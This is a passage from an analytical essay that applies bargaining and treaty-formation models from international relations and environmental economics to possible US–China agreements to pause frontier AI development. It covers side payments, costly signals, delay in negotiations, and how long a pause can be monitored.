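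Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argued that mutual optimism based on private information can't cause a war that happens only if both sides choose it. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. A player who ignored the other's reasoning would play with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob plays only with those numbers, Alice can't win with a 4, so she should play only with a 5 or 6. Bob can reason the same way, so a 5 can't win either. That leaves only sixes, which would tie, and the fee makes a tie worse than not playing, so nobody plays. Similarly, a state whose rival is willing to fight should suspect that the rival knows something it doesn't.

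The result also holds for leaders who sometimes ignore bad news. But Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that it may fail if the leaders' priors differ for reasons unrelated to information. This exception is important for AI, where the parties may well start from different priors.

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar replied that Fey and Ramsay's model gives each side too much power, because it lets either state impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. The objection is especially strong for an AI race, because no state can impose a joint pause, and a state that stops while its rival continues only falls behind.

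Slantchev and Tarar prefer a model in which one state makes a single offer without knowing whether its rival is strong or weak. Either kind of rival will accept a generous offer, but only a weak one will accept a stingy offer. War occurs when the first state is confident that its rival is weak and makes a stingy offer, but the rival is strong. Their use of "optimism" is debatable, since the first state is optimistic that its offer will be accepted and may not expect to win a war, but the model still describes a real difficulty for negotiators.

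In the AI example, suppose the worried state doesn't know whether its stronger rival has a q of 2% or 6%. At 6%, the rival values the race at −0.164 and would pause without being offered anything, but at 2% it would want at least 0.212. By offering nothing, the worried state might save 0.212, but it risks a race that it values at −2.12. The gamble makes sense only if the worried state thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the rival has the lower q. If the state making the offer had a q of only 2%, it would gamble whenever it thought that chance was below 37%, so a more worried state is less likely to lose a deal by offering too little.

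A side payment also doesn't unravel as Alice and Bob's game does, because both states gain by avoiding a catastrophe, whereas Alice can gain only at Bob's expense. The worried state's eagerness to pay might make the sceptical state suspect that the worried state has seen alarming evidence. If the sceptical state's q then rose to 8%, its race value would fall to −0.352 and it would be more willing to take the payment. If the sceptical state's calm instead lowered the worried state's q to 8%, the worried state would still pay up to 1.088.

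### Why stated estimates are unreliable

The parties still have to agree on a price within the range. Suppose they choose the midpoint, calculated from the estimates of catastrophe risk that each side announces. If both sides announce their estimates honestly, the price would be 1.166, but each side can get better terms by understating its worry.

| Worried state claims a q of | Sceptical state claims a q of | Announced range | Price |
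|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (true) | 2% (true) | 0.212 to 2.12 | 1.166 |
| 2% | 2% (true) | 0.212 to 0.572 | 0.392 |
| 20% (true) | 0% | 0.4 to 2.12 | 1.26 |
| 2% | 0% | 0.4 to 0.572 | 0.486 |
| 0% | 0% | 0.4 only | 0.4 |

The worried state saves 0.774 by claiming a q of 2%. The sceptical state gains only 0.094 by claiming a q of zero, because its true q is already close to zero, so the worried state has a much stronger motive to lie. If both claim zero, the announced range shrinks to a single point, and any cost of running the treaty would eliminate it. The states could then race even though their true estimates leave plenty of room for a deal.

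A rival should therefore give little weight to a government's statement that it isn't concerned about extinction. Fearon proves a version of this for war. In his model, one state decides how much to demand after hearing the other describe what it would fight for. If talk carries no penalty and the first state doesn't choose at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears. If its demand did depend on what it heard, the other state would make whichever announcement produced the smallest demand, whether or not it was resolute, so the announcement would carry no information.

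He illustrates the problem with the July crisis of 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they knew Russia would want to sound firm whether or not it meant to fight. One of them had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

The same doubt applies to shared language about AI. When Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Both leaders could adopt the term without giving anything up, so the agreement is poor evidence of what either believes.

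### Signals that cost something

A state can reveal its true estimate by making a sacrifice it would not make if its estimate were different. Fearon's examples from disputes that might lead to war are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that would damage a leader politically at home if broken. A worried state might show its concern by slowing its own AI projects.

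Whether this would convince anyone depends on what the slowdown achieves. Suppose it reduces the worried state's chance of winning from 30% to 20% and does nothing for safety. By its own estimate, the state then loses 0.16. A state in the same position with a q of 2% would lose 0.196, so a sceptic could fake concern for only a slightly larger loss. Now suppose the slowdown also eases the pressure on both sides and reduces the chance of catastrophe by a quarter. The worried state gains 0.26, while the sceptic would lose 0.154. An observer could then infer that a state that slowed down was probably worried.

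Slowing down is most useful when both states are secretly worried and each fears that the other will race. It can show a rival that mutual restraint is possible. Against a real sceptic, it also reveals the worried state's bargaining position and could raise the price from 0.392 to 1.166. The worried state would still be much better off paying the higher price than ending up in a race, which it values at −2.12.

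A country with a narrow lead would risk losing it by pausing alone to signal concern. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States did this, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The United States could demonstrate concern with a short pause, but a long one would use up the lead that gives it much of its bargaining power.

A sceptical state that wants a higher payment has to prove that it is unworried, and the convincing way to do that is to speed up. Suppose the stronger state does so, raising its chance of winning from 70% to 80% and the chance of catastrophe by a quarter. With a q of 2%, it gains 0.148. If it were secretly worried, with a q of 20%, it would lose 0.32. Speeding up is therefore good evidence of scepticism, but it also makes catastrophe more likely. Fearon finds the same difficulty in war, where a state may run a real risk of fighting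 to show that it isn't bluffing.

Other actions are harder to interpret. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and now allows Nvidia, under certain conditions, to sell China its H200 chips, which are powerful enough for advanced AI work. Rendall and colleagues think this suggests that Washington has not consistently behaved as though it were in a race. That may be right, but the sales don't show how likely American leaders think catastrophe is, because a government that thought superintelligence was far off, or one that gave in to industry lobbying, might make the same decision.

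Even a convincing signal of worry might not change a rival's own estimate of the risk. Fearon says that leaders in a crisis often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight, but he knows of no clear case in which they concluded from an opponent's firmness that they were less likely to win. If AI negotiations follow the same pattern, a slowdown by the worried state could persuade the sceptical one that its rival is afraid, but not that the fear is justified. The sceptical state would then know enough to negotiate compensation for its restraint, but it would still need that compensation to agree.

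### What could serve as payment

American and Chinese leaders already discuss AI alongside trade. Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, and that the chips Washington had licensed for sale were still not shipping in September. At a summit later that month, the two presidents agreed to create an AI safety channel. The summit also covered tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on $30 billion* (2026). Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the White House also said China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028.

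These reports show that the same leaders can put AI and ordinary goods on one agenda, which a side payment would require. They don't establish that either side made a trade concession in return for the AI channel, and a channel for talking about incidents doesn't restrain anyone's development.

Some prizes are hard to divide. If the first state to build superintelligence gains lasting control over the others, that position can't be split among them. Fearon doubts that such indivisibility is often the real obstacle, because states can link issues or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. In other cases, domestic politics rules out a compromise that is possible in principle. Before the Franco-Prussian war, the two rival candidates for the Spanish throne could have taken turns, but nobody proposed it. A pause avoids the problem to some extent, since neither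 side gets the prize. The parties need to divide only the payments and the use of existing AI, both of which can be divided into small amounts. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant countries security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

### Payments that strengthen a rival

Advanced chips are valuable and China wants more of them, but they can make the recipient a stronger competitor. If a shipment raises the sceptical state's chance of winning from 70% to 80%, that state's race value rises from 0.212 to 0.408, while the worried state's falls from −2.12 to −2.28. The sceptical state could accept the chips, then threaten to leave the agreement and demand more.

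Fearon describes a similar problem with strategically important territory. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for further concessions. The two countries then fought a destructive war. But Fearon adds that this problem should lead to war only if the smallest possible transfer causes a large jump in one side's chances of winning. A seller can deliver chips in small batches and stop shipments if the buyer breaks the agreement. Coal purchases and tariff cuts are safer still, because they do little to help the recipient win an AI race.

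Chips would also be the wrong thing to offer if the United States were the sceptical state. It leads in AI and its president has dismissed fears of extinction, so under this model China would be the one making the offer. Chinese purchases of American coal would at least benefit the United States, but they count as a concession only to the extent that China would otherwise have bought less or paid a lower price. It is also unclear whether the Chinese government is more worried than the American one.

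### Promises that later governments can break

Annual payments look safer for the worried state than one large payment, because it can stop paying if the sceptical state cheats. But a long pause may shrink the sceptical state's lead. If its chance of winning falls from 70% to 50%, its race value falls from +0.212 to −0.18. It would then prefer an unpaid pause to a race, so the worried state would have little reason to keep paying. A sceptical state that foresees this will ask for the money in advance, and the worried state then has to trust it not to take the money and resume development.

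Fearon uses the same reasoning to explain preventive war. A declining state may attack a rising one even if both would prefer a lasting settlement, because the rising state can't credibly promise not to demand more once it is stronger. A leading AI power that pauses while others catch up would be in a similar position. Payments that grew as its lead disappeared could compensate it if the payer could be held to them.

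A change of government can make the agreed payment too high even if the balance of power stays the same. Suppose a worried government agrees to pay 1.166 a year for an annual pause, and voters replace it with a government whose q is 2%. The new government would think the pause was worth at most 0.572 a year and would want to cancel. A more worried government could also come to power in the sceptical state and be willing to pause for nothing, but it would have no reason to tell the payer.

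### Domestic groups with their own estimates

The model treats each state as having one q, but governments have to win over legislatures, companies and security agencies that may disagree. If a group in the sceptical state thinks the chance of catastrophe is zero and can block the treaty, the lowest acceptable payment rises from 0.212 to 0.4. If a group in the worried state has a q of 2% and can also block the treaty, the highest acceptable payment falls from 2.12 to 0.572. With both vetoes, the range of acceptable payments is less than a tenth of its original width. It disappears if the second group thinks its country has an even chance of winning, because that group would pay no more than 0.18.

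Compensation may also not reach the people who lose from a pause. If a state receives tariff cuts in return for banning large training runs, its exporters gain while its AI companies and their investors lose. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying behind the idea of an AI race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare it with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. A government that relies on such companies to assess its rival's strength and the technology's dangers may enter negotiations with their estimates instead of its own.

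Different parts of a government's policy can also conflict. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, while Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). If a worried state offers market access while its trade officials restrict it, the sceptical state will discount the offer and demand more in return for a pause.

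## Why negotiators wait to be proved right

Two states can both prefer a restraint agreement to a race and still put off signing one. A government that refuses today's terms can negotiate again next year, and if it expects a stronger bargaining position by then, it will want compensation for signing early. If both governments expect their positions to improve, there may be no terms today that satisfy them both.

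Suppose two states are dividing the gains from a deal worth 1 today. If they don't settle today, they get one more chance, when the gains will be worth 0.8. After that there is nothing left. Whoever makes the final offer can keep nearly everything, because the other side gets nothing by refusing. If each state is sure that it will make that offer, each expects 0.8 from waiting and demands at least that much now. Together they demand at least 1.6 when only 1 is available, so the states wait, although both know that waiting destroys a fifth of the gains. They would also wait with any other rate of loss that leaves more than half the gains.

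### Why lasting optimism doesn't cause delay

Economists have long used this reasoning to explain why strikes and lawsuits drag on. In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003), Yildiz showed that the reasoning holds only if the talks are short.

Now the same two states have four dates instead of two, and the gains, worth 1 in total on the first date, keep 60% of their value from each date to the next. Each state is sure that it will make every offer. On the third date, each expects to take everything on the fourth, so each demands at least 0.6 of what is then available, and they can't agree. On the second date, both know that a refusal means waiting two more dates, so each would accept 0.36, and whoever makes the offer keeps 0.64. On the first date, each expects to keep that 0.64 on the second, which is worth only 0.38 a date earlier. The two demands of 0.38 add up to less than 1, so the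 states sign immediately.

Yildiz measures optimism at a given date by adding the probabilities that each side gives itself of making the offer, then subtracting 1. If the result stays at zero or above for long enough, the parties settle at once, however high it is. Making the offer is valuable only because refusing it would destroy something, and in long talks one more refusal destroys only one round's worth of value. If both sides will be just as demanding next round, waiting gains them little. For example, if each round of delay destroys 10% of the value and each side is certain it will make every offer, the shares they expect next round add up to about 1.05 times the total. That is worth about 0.95 today, which is less than the total available now, so a deal is possible.

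This immediate agreement theorem covers two parties who can transfer value freely, know each other's beliefs, and don't change their minds about future offers during the talks. It applies to optimism about shares in a future agreement, but not to optimism about what a party could get by walking out, which doesn't need the other side's consent. If each side is sure that it could leave next round and collect 0.6, and a round of delay reduces the value of any payoff by 10%, each demands 0.54 today and there is no deal, however long the talks last. A state can also race without the other's consent, so the theorem doesn't apply to two states that both expect to win the race.

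Yildiz also considers talks that may collapse after any refusal, leaving both sides with nothing, where the parties disagree about how likely a collapse is. This disagreement is the closest parallel to disagreement about catastrophe, and it causes no delay. Suppose one more round remains, each state is equally likely to make the final offer, and the worried state sees a 20% chance of catastrophe before then while the sceptical state sees 2%. The worried state will accept a share of 0.40 today and the sceptical state 0.49, together less than the whole, so they can settle. The difference in their estimates only affects who gets the better terms. Disagreement causes delay only if the parties will find out who is right while they can still bargain.

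### More parties and fixed dates

Lasting optimism can cause delay when three or more parties must all consent. Ali (2006), in *Waiting to settle*, gives an example with three players and five dates, in which the gains keep 57% of their value each round and each player is sure that they will make every offer. On the second date, the player making the offer can win the other two's consent by giving them 0.2 each, and keep 0.6. On the first date, each player expects to get that 0.6 a round later, which is worth 0.34 now. All three therefore demand 0.34, which adds up to slightly more than 1, so they wait a round and lose 43% of the gains.

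Optimism can be much greater with more parties, because they can all expect the same future advantage. Ali's condition for delay in long talks is that total optimism, multiplied by the share of value that survives each round, exceeds 1. Two parties can never reach that level, and three can do so only if on average each puts its chance of making the next offer above two-thirds. In one of Ali's simulations, seven parties who were each 90% sure of making the next offer, and who lost 20% of the value each round, waited three rounds and lost 49%. The loss almost disappears if the parties can make offers frequently. Diplomats can exchange drafts every week, so this problem would matter mostly where real decisions have to wait for summits.

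A fixed date can also hold up a two-party deal. Simsek and Yildiz (2016), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, assume that bargaining power changes only when something important happens, such as an election. Suppose an election will settle the balance of power permanently, and each side expects to have three-quarters of the power afterwards. If a deal after the election is worth more than two-thirds of a deal today, each side expects waiting to bring it more than half of today's gains. They can't both get that much today, so they wait. Simsek and Yildiz cite the political scientist David Mayhew, who found that between 1947 and 1990 Congress passed 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. Deadlines delay agreement in a similar way. In 2011, American party leaders agreed to raise the debt ceiling on 31 July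 and passed the law on 2 August, a day before the Treasury might have defaulted.

The effect is weaker when nobody knows exactly when the deadline will fall. A restraint agreement has to be reached before superintelligence arrives, but that date is very uncertain, so it is less likely than a debt ceiling to produce a last-minute agreement. Elections have known dates, so they are more likely to make AI negotiators wait.

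But an offer from abroad can change who wins an election. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models a foreign power that bargains with a country whose voters will soon choose between a dovish and a hawkish leader. Its main example is the Iran nuclear deal. The talks and the later American withdrawal strengthened Iranian hardliners, and in 2021 Iranians elected Ebrahim Raisi, who wanted more sanctions relief in return for reviving the agreement. A government that waits for a friendlier partner may therefore help bring a more hostile one to power.

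### Waiting to persuade

Delay becomes much more likely when the parties expect to learn something. In *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004), two players again disagree about who will make future offers, but now they watch who makes each offer and revise their beliefs. Each optimistic player expects these observations to prove it right, and so expects its opponent to change its mind and accept worse terms.

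Suppose each state thinks it has an 80% chance of making any given offer, and holds that belief about as firmly as if it had seen ten earlier rounds. Their optimism, the amount by which their two probabilities add up to more than 1, starts at 0.6 and falls to 6/(t + 10) after t rounds. Each round of delay reduces the gains from agreement by 1%. The states stop waiting roughly when another round of evidence would reduce their optimism by less than the share of the gains lost in that round. The corrected limits in a later survey, *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010), imply that they settle after 6 to 14 rounds, having lost 6% to 13% of the gains. They still disagree when they sign, since their probabilities of making the next offer add up to at least 1.25. Waiting until the disagreement was too small to matter would have taken about 584 rounds.

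Both states can work out the settlement date at the start, and nothing that happens in the meantime changes it. They still can't sign earlier, because they don't know what the terms will be on that date and each expects them to be in its favor. Delay is certain here, whereas in models of private information it is only possible, because some kinds of opponent settle at once.

Stubbornness, surprisingly, speeds up agreement. If the two states held the same 80% beliefs as firmly as if they had seen a hundred earlier rounds, neither would hope to persuade the other and they would sign at once. Patience lengthens the delay, because a patient state loses little by waiting and still gains a lot if it wins the argument.

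The best evidence for this mechanism comes from lawsuits. Yildiz describes work by Yasutora Watanabe, who fitted a model of this type to medical malpractice cases in Florida between 1985 and 1999. The model reproduced the pattern of delays well. Its fitted average time from filing to settlement was 6.6 quarters, compared with an actual average of 7.4. Watanabe estimated that plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning in court at 96%, while defendants put it at 30%. The true figure was about 50%. Watanabe inferred these beliefs by fitting the model rather than by asking the litigants, so the study shows that optimism and learning can account for the delays, but not that they were the only cause.

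### A safety test with disputed odds

Suppose the worried state and the sceptical state have agreed on a safety test for advanced AI, with a result due in two years. The worried state thinks the leading systems have a 60% chance of failing, while the sceptical state thinks the chance is 10%. A failure would alarm the sceptical state and make it willing to accept a smaller share of the gains from a deal, so the worried state would get 0.7 of them. After a pass, the worried state would get only 0.3.

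The worried state expects 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.54. The sceptical state expects 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.66. These expectations add up to 1.20, so the two states will wait if a deal made in two years keeps more than 83% of its present value, a loss of less than about 9% a year.

The excess of 0.20 is the gap between their forecasts (0.5) multiplied by the gap between the worried state's two possible shares (0.4). A test that hardly affects the terms is therefore much less of an obstacle. If the worried state would get 0.55 after a failure and 0.45 after a pass, the expectations add up to only 1.05, and the states will wait only if a delayed deal keeps more than 95% of its value. Announcing a decisive test can therefore delay a treaty. Two states that expected to divide the gains equally would have signed at once, but the test gives each a reason to hold out.

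The worried state may also fear that catastrophe will come before the result does. If the sceptical state sees a 2% chance of that, its discount factor (the fraction of future value that it counts today) is 0.98, and it will demand a share of about 0.65 to sign now. The worried state will accept the remaining 0.35 only if its own discount factor is about 0.65 or lower, meaning it sees at least a 35% chance of catastrophe within two years. At 20%, it would still rather wait. Fear can therefore lead the worried state to sign sooner, but for little more than it would have got if the systems had passed.

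The 35% figure is based on treating catastrophe as only the loss of the deal. If catastrophe also did each state harm equal to all the gains, states would sign if they put the risk at about 11%. If the harm were four times the gains, just over 2% would be enough. A state that thinks extinction is far worse than a bad treaty has reason to wait for a test only if it thinks the waiting period is quite safe. It might, for instance, think that most of its 20% risk comes from systems that nobody will build for another five years.

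### The cost of waiting when computing power grows

Waiting can also make an agreement harder to enforce. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue to install chips. If the follower secretly resumed development on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year of pausing it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more computing power. The leader's visible advantage would be the same, but the leader would have less time to notice the violation and respond.

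More intensive monitoring can make up for the lost time, but it costs more. In Gan's main example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1.0, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. To deter cheating, inspectors must have about a 32% chance of catching it in time. The two countries will pay for that much monitoring instead of racing only while the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up, which stops being true at month 18.9 of the pause. By month 24, monitoring would cost each country 1.8, more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing.

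| Change to Gan's main example | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of every 6 | 10.9 |
| The leader needs 2 months to restart development | 10.9 |
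| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |

Each row changes only one thing. The model no longer applies by month 31.8, so cooperation doesn't fail then. The pause is due to last 36 months, and with so little of it left, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up.

These months are counted from the start of a pause, not from the start of negotiations, so a year of negotiating doesn't simply take 12 months off the 18.9. During that year, both states would keep improving their systems, and the gap between them could widen or narrow. The figures apply more directly to states that pause first and wait for evidence afterwards. If a two-year safety test began with the pause, its results would arrive at month 24, five months after the countries in the main example had stopped being willing to pay for monitoring. With matched safety research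 or cheaper monitoring, the pause would last long enough for them to see the results.

Gan took several inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including the follower's six-month lag, its 12-month catch-up time and a 75% chance of catastrophe from development at full speed. These inputs are the group's judgements, not measurements, and Gan fitted the model's equations to reproduce them. Gan assumed the payoffs, the cost of monitoring, a doubling of computing power every six months and a leader's ability to cheat that stays constant at 12 months. If growing computing power also helps a cheating leader, the limit could fall to month 12.4. The direction of the effect is more believable than any of the dates.

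Signing very early can also be a problem. The main example assumes that a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe and a joint pause 10%, and that both countries accept these figures. If Gan instead uses the risks from the forecasting group's scenario, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

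### How well delay models fit states

In most of these models, bargaining power comes from the right to make the next offer. Nobody assigns that right in talks between governments, but Yildiz treats it as a stand-in for other kinds of power, such as the support of a mediator or a powerful third party, which may shift between sides during a long conflict. In AI talks, power would depend more on chips, the quality of each side's models, allies and domestic politics. These usually change through visible events, so the model by Simsek and Yildiz, in which power lasts until something important happens, fits better than one in which power can change hands every round. But it still leaves out a state's freedom to abandon the talks and race ahead.

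Expected evidence is a closer match, since developers release new models every few months and each release gives both sides a chance to say they were right. But waiting helps only if the evidence will change the other side's terms. A court can impose its verdict on a defendant who disagrees, but no judge can make a sceptical state accept the result of a safety test. A sceptic with a low enough prior may hardly change its estimate of the risk after a failed test. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that even a disaster short of extinction would not slow a winner-takes-all race, because the prize would remain. Tan is writing about states deciding when to deploy AI, not when to sign a treaty. But if sceptical governments reason that way, a worried state that waits for a warning to persuade them will wait in vain. It would do better to settle early, provided there are terms that both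 sides prefer to racing.

The least realistic assumption here is that each side knows how optimistic the other is. Governments seldom publish even their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. In these models, they have another reason to misstate their beliefs, because an opponent who thinks they are optimistic gives way sooner. The opponent then has a reason to hold out and see whether the optimism is real. Yildiz expects this to lengthen delays, but warns that the results would be specific to each example. Jonathan Weinstein and Yildiz have proved that very small departures from shared knowledge can make any settlement date, and any division of the gains, the only rational outcome. So no model of this kind can predict when two secretive governments will sign.

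## Whether resolving uncertainty before signing helps

Better evidence may not make agreement easier, though governments that wait for it usually assume it will. Economists who study environmental treaties have found that countries sometimes cooperate less once they know the facts, even if they agreed on the odds beforehand.

Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, describe two opposing views. Young (1994) thought that uncertainty helps, because countries can settle before they learn who will win or lose and harden their positions. Economists call this lack of knowledge a veil of uncertainty. Cooper (1989) expected countries to agree only after most of the uncertainty had gone.

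### Signing before anyone knows who gains

Na and Shin (1998) supported Young's view with a three-country model, which Finus and Pintassilgo (2010) restate and extend in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*. Each country decides whether to join a treaty and then how much to cut its pollution. Each unit cut, whichever country makes it, is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third. Cutting x units costs a country x²/2. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while a country outside the treaty chooses the cut that is best for itself.

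Suppose nobody yet knows which country is which, so each expects to gain 2 per unit cut. If all three sign, each cuts 6 units, for a total of 18, and expects a net gain of 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. If one stays out, it cuts 2 units and the others cut 4 each. The outsider then expects a net gain of 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, the same as if it had signed. The model assumes that an indifferent country joins, so all three sign.

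Suppose they learn their gains before signing. The country that gains least would get nothing from the full treaty, because its benefit of 18 only covers its costs. It would get 10.5 outside the treaty, so it stays out. The middle country would get 9.5 in a treaty with the remaining country and 10 without one, so it stays out too. The three countries' combined payoff falls from 54 to 29.

A tie is a weak basis for the claim that ignorance produces a full treaty. The claim is stronger if countries sign before they know their gains but learn them before choosing their cuts. Membership is then worth 18 on average, compared with 17 for staying out. But the country that turns out to gain least would do better by 10.5 if it could withdraw, which the model doesn't allow, so signing early helps only if governments stay in after learning how little they gain.

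The full treaty also depends on there being only three countries. With four or more, Finus and Pintassilgo find that three countries sign if they don't know their gains, and two sign if they do. Knowing the gains still does harm, but neither treaty achieves much.

Uncertainty about who will gain or lose can also block a deal. In *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements*, Finus and Pintassilgo (2009) cite work by Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) on trade reforms that would benefit a country overall. People who can't tell in advance whether they will gain from such a reform tend to favour the status quo.

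### The size of the danger and who bears it

Finus and Pintassilgo argue that learning does harm only in exceptional cases, mainly when countries already know the total benefit of cooperation and are uncertain only about how it will be divided. When countries are uncertain about the total, learning usually helps.

To see why, suppose the three countries are identical, and each will gain either 1 or 3 from every unit cut, with equal probability. If they never find out which, each cuts 6 units and expects a payoff of 18, as before. If they do find out, each cuts 3 units if the gain is 1 and 9 units if it is 3. Each then receives 4.5 or 40.5, an average of 22.5. Knowing the gain lets them match their cuts to it, and gives none of them a new reason to leave.

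Side payments can remove much of the harm from learning who gains. In the original example, the country that gains most gets 36 from the full treaty and would get 22.5 outside it. If it paid the country that gains least anything from 10.5 to 13.5, all three would be willing to sign even knowing their positions. With at least ten countries, Finus and Pintassilgo find that learning combined with payments gives a better total result than ignorance. Differences between countries then help because a treaty can spread the work more efficiently and members can share the savings. The calculation optimistically assumes that arranging the payments costs nothing.

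When both the total and its division are uncertain, a small group without side payments does best by signing first, then learning, then deciding how much to do. In the model, learning before signing is the worst of the three possibilities if there are fewer than 29 countries. With side payments, learning before signing is at least as good as learning later.

An AI race involves both kinds of uncertainty. Extinction would harm every state, so evidence about its probability mainly concerns the total danger. Evidence about who is ahead, or whose economy would lose most from a pause, concerns the division of gains and losses. These results therefore support studying the danger early and signing before the race has a clear leader. It may be too late to sign before there is a clear leader, since the United States already leads and its government knows it.

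### Treaties that offer only two choices

Kolstad and Ulph reach a gloomier conclusion about learning, although in their model every country faces the same danger. Each of N countries either pollutes or stops. Polluting gives a country a benefit of 1 and does damage g to every country, including itself. A treaty's members will stop only if there are enough of them that one country's pollution does them at least 1 in total damage. Any member beyond that number can leave and pollute while the others still stop, so the stable number of members is 1/g, rounded up.

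A graver danger therefore produces a smaller treaty. With ten countries, eight sign if g is 0.125, but only two sign if g is 0.5, so the other eight continue to pollute when pollution does the most harm. The table assumes the two values are equally likely. The countries' total payoff would be 0 if all ten stopped polluting and −21.25 if none did.

| When the countries learn g | Average number of members | Expected total payoff |
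|---|---|---|
| After all decisions | 4 | −12.75 |
| Before signing | 5 | −16.25 |
| After signing, before acting | 2 | −17.25 |

Learning how grave the danger is before signing increases average membership but makes the result worse, because the extra members sign when the danger is small. Learning it after signing is worse still in this example. Any one of eight members could leave knowing that the other seven would still stop if the danger proved grave, so the larger treaty would not last.

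Finus and Pintassilgo get a different answer because countries in their model can choose how much to cut emissions. In Kolstad and Ulph's model, the choice is all or nothing, so information affects only who signs and whether the members act. A complete pause on frontier development resembles that all-or-nothing choice. Governments could make more use of new information under a limit on training runs that they can raise or lower.

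Whether learning before signing helps also depends on countries' attitudes to risk. In *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2018) find that if countries care only about average outcomes, ignorance gives the best result in Kolstad and Ulph's model for most parameter values. If countries are strongly averse to risk, learning before signing is best for most values. Governments facing possible extinction may well be that cautious. But the model assumes that no harm occurs while countries wait to learn, which may not be true in an AI race.

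### Known and unknown thresholds

In these models, each extra unit of pollution does the same harm. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) examines the case where disaster strikes only when total pollution crosses a threshold.

A game from *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) illustrates the mechanism. Ten players can each buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought pays each player €0.05. If the group buys fewer than 150 chips, each player loses €15. An equal share of the 150 is 15 chips per player, ten cheap and five expensive.

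If the other nine players have done their share, a player who withholds one expensive chip saves €0.95 and loses €15, so nobody wants to withhold one. Everyone buying nothing is also stable, because one person can't reach the threshold alone, so the game is a stag hunt.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. A chip costs €1 and is worth €0.20 to the buyer, including the €0.05, but €2 to the group, so the players again face a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, the dilemma arises when the range is wider than about 15.8 chips.

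Barrett's 20-country example shows how demanding this condition can be. If the threshold is known to be 600 units of pollution cuts, each country will do its share as long as it would lose at least 421 (in the model's units) from a disaster. If the threshold is known only to lie between 590 and 610, that minimum loss rises to 8,703. Yet avoiding disaster for certain is worth the joint effort once the loss reaches 55.

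Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be doesn't have this effect. A country that cares only about the average outcome can replace the unknown loss with its expected value and make the same calculation. Barrett's example is the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. People knew the deadline but not how much damage to expect.

### What happened in the laboratory

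Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave €40 to each student in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without communicating. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

When the risk was 90%, five of the ten groups reached the target. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which used the same game, describes this as the best result and says most groups across the experiment failed. People contributed more when the risk was high, but *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups narrowly missed the target, so their contributions didn't protect them.

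If everyone paid an equal share, each player was certain to keep €20. If no one paid, each kept an average of €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Groups facing the lowest risk did better by keeping their money, so their failure wasn't a mistake. Only the 90% version clearly tests whether people can act together against a danger worth avoiding.

Barrett blames the failures at 90% mainly on the ban on communication, and shows how a treaty could have prevented them. Suppose five players sign and one refuses. The five contribute €84, leaving the sixth to choose between paying the missing €36 and accepting a 90% chance of losing everything. Either choice leaves the sixth player with an expected €4, compared with €20 from signing. Communication helped in a similar experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, in which groups that could exchange non-binding pledges were much more likely to avoid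 the loss.

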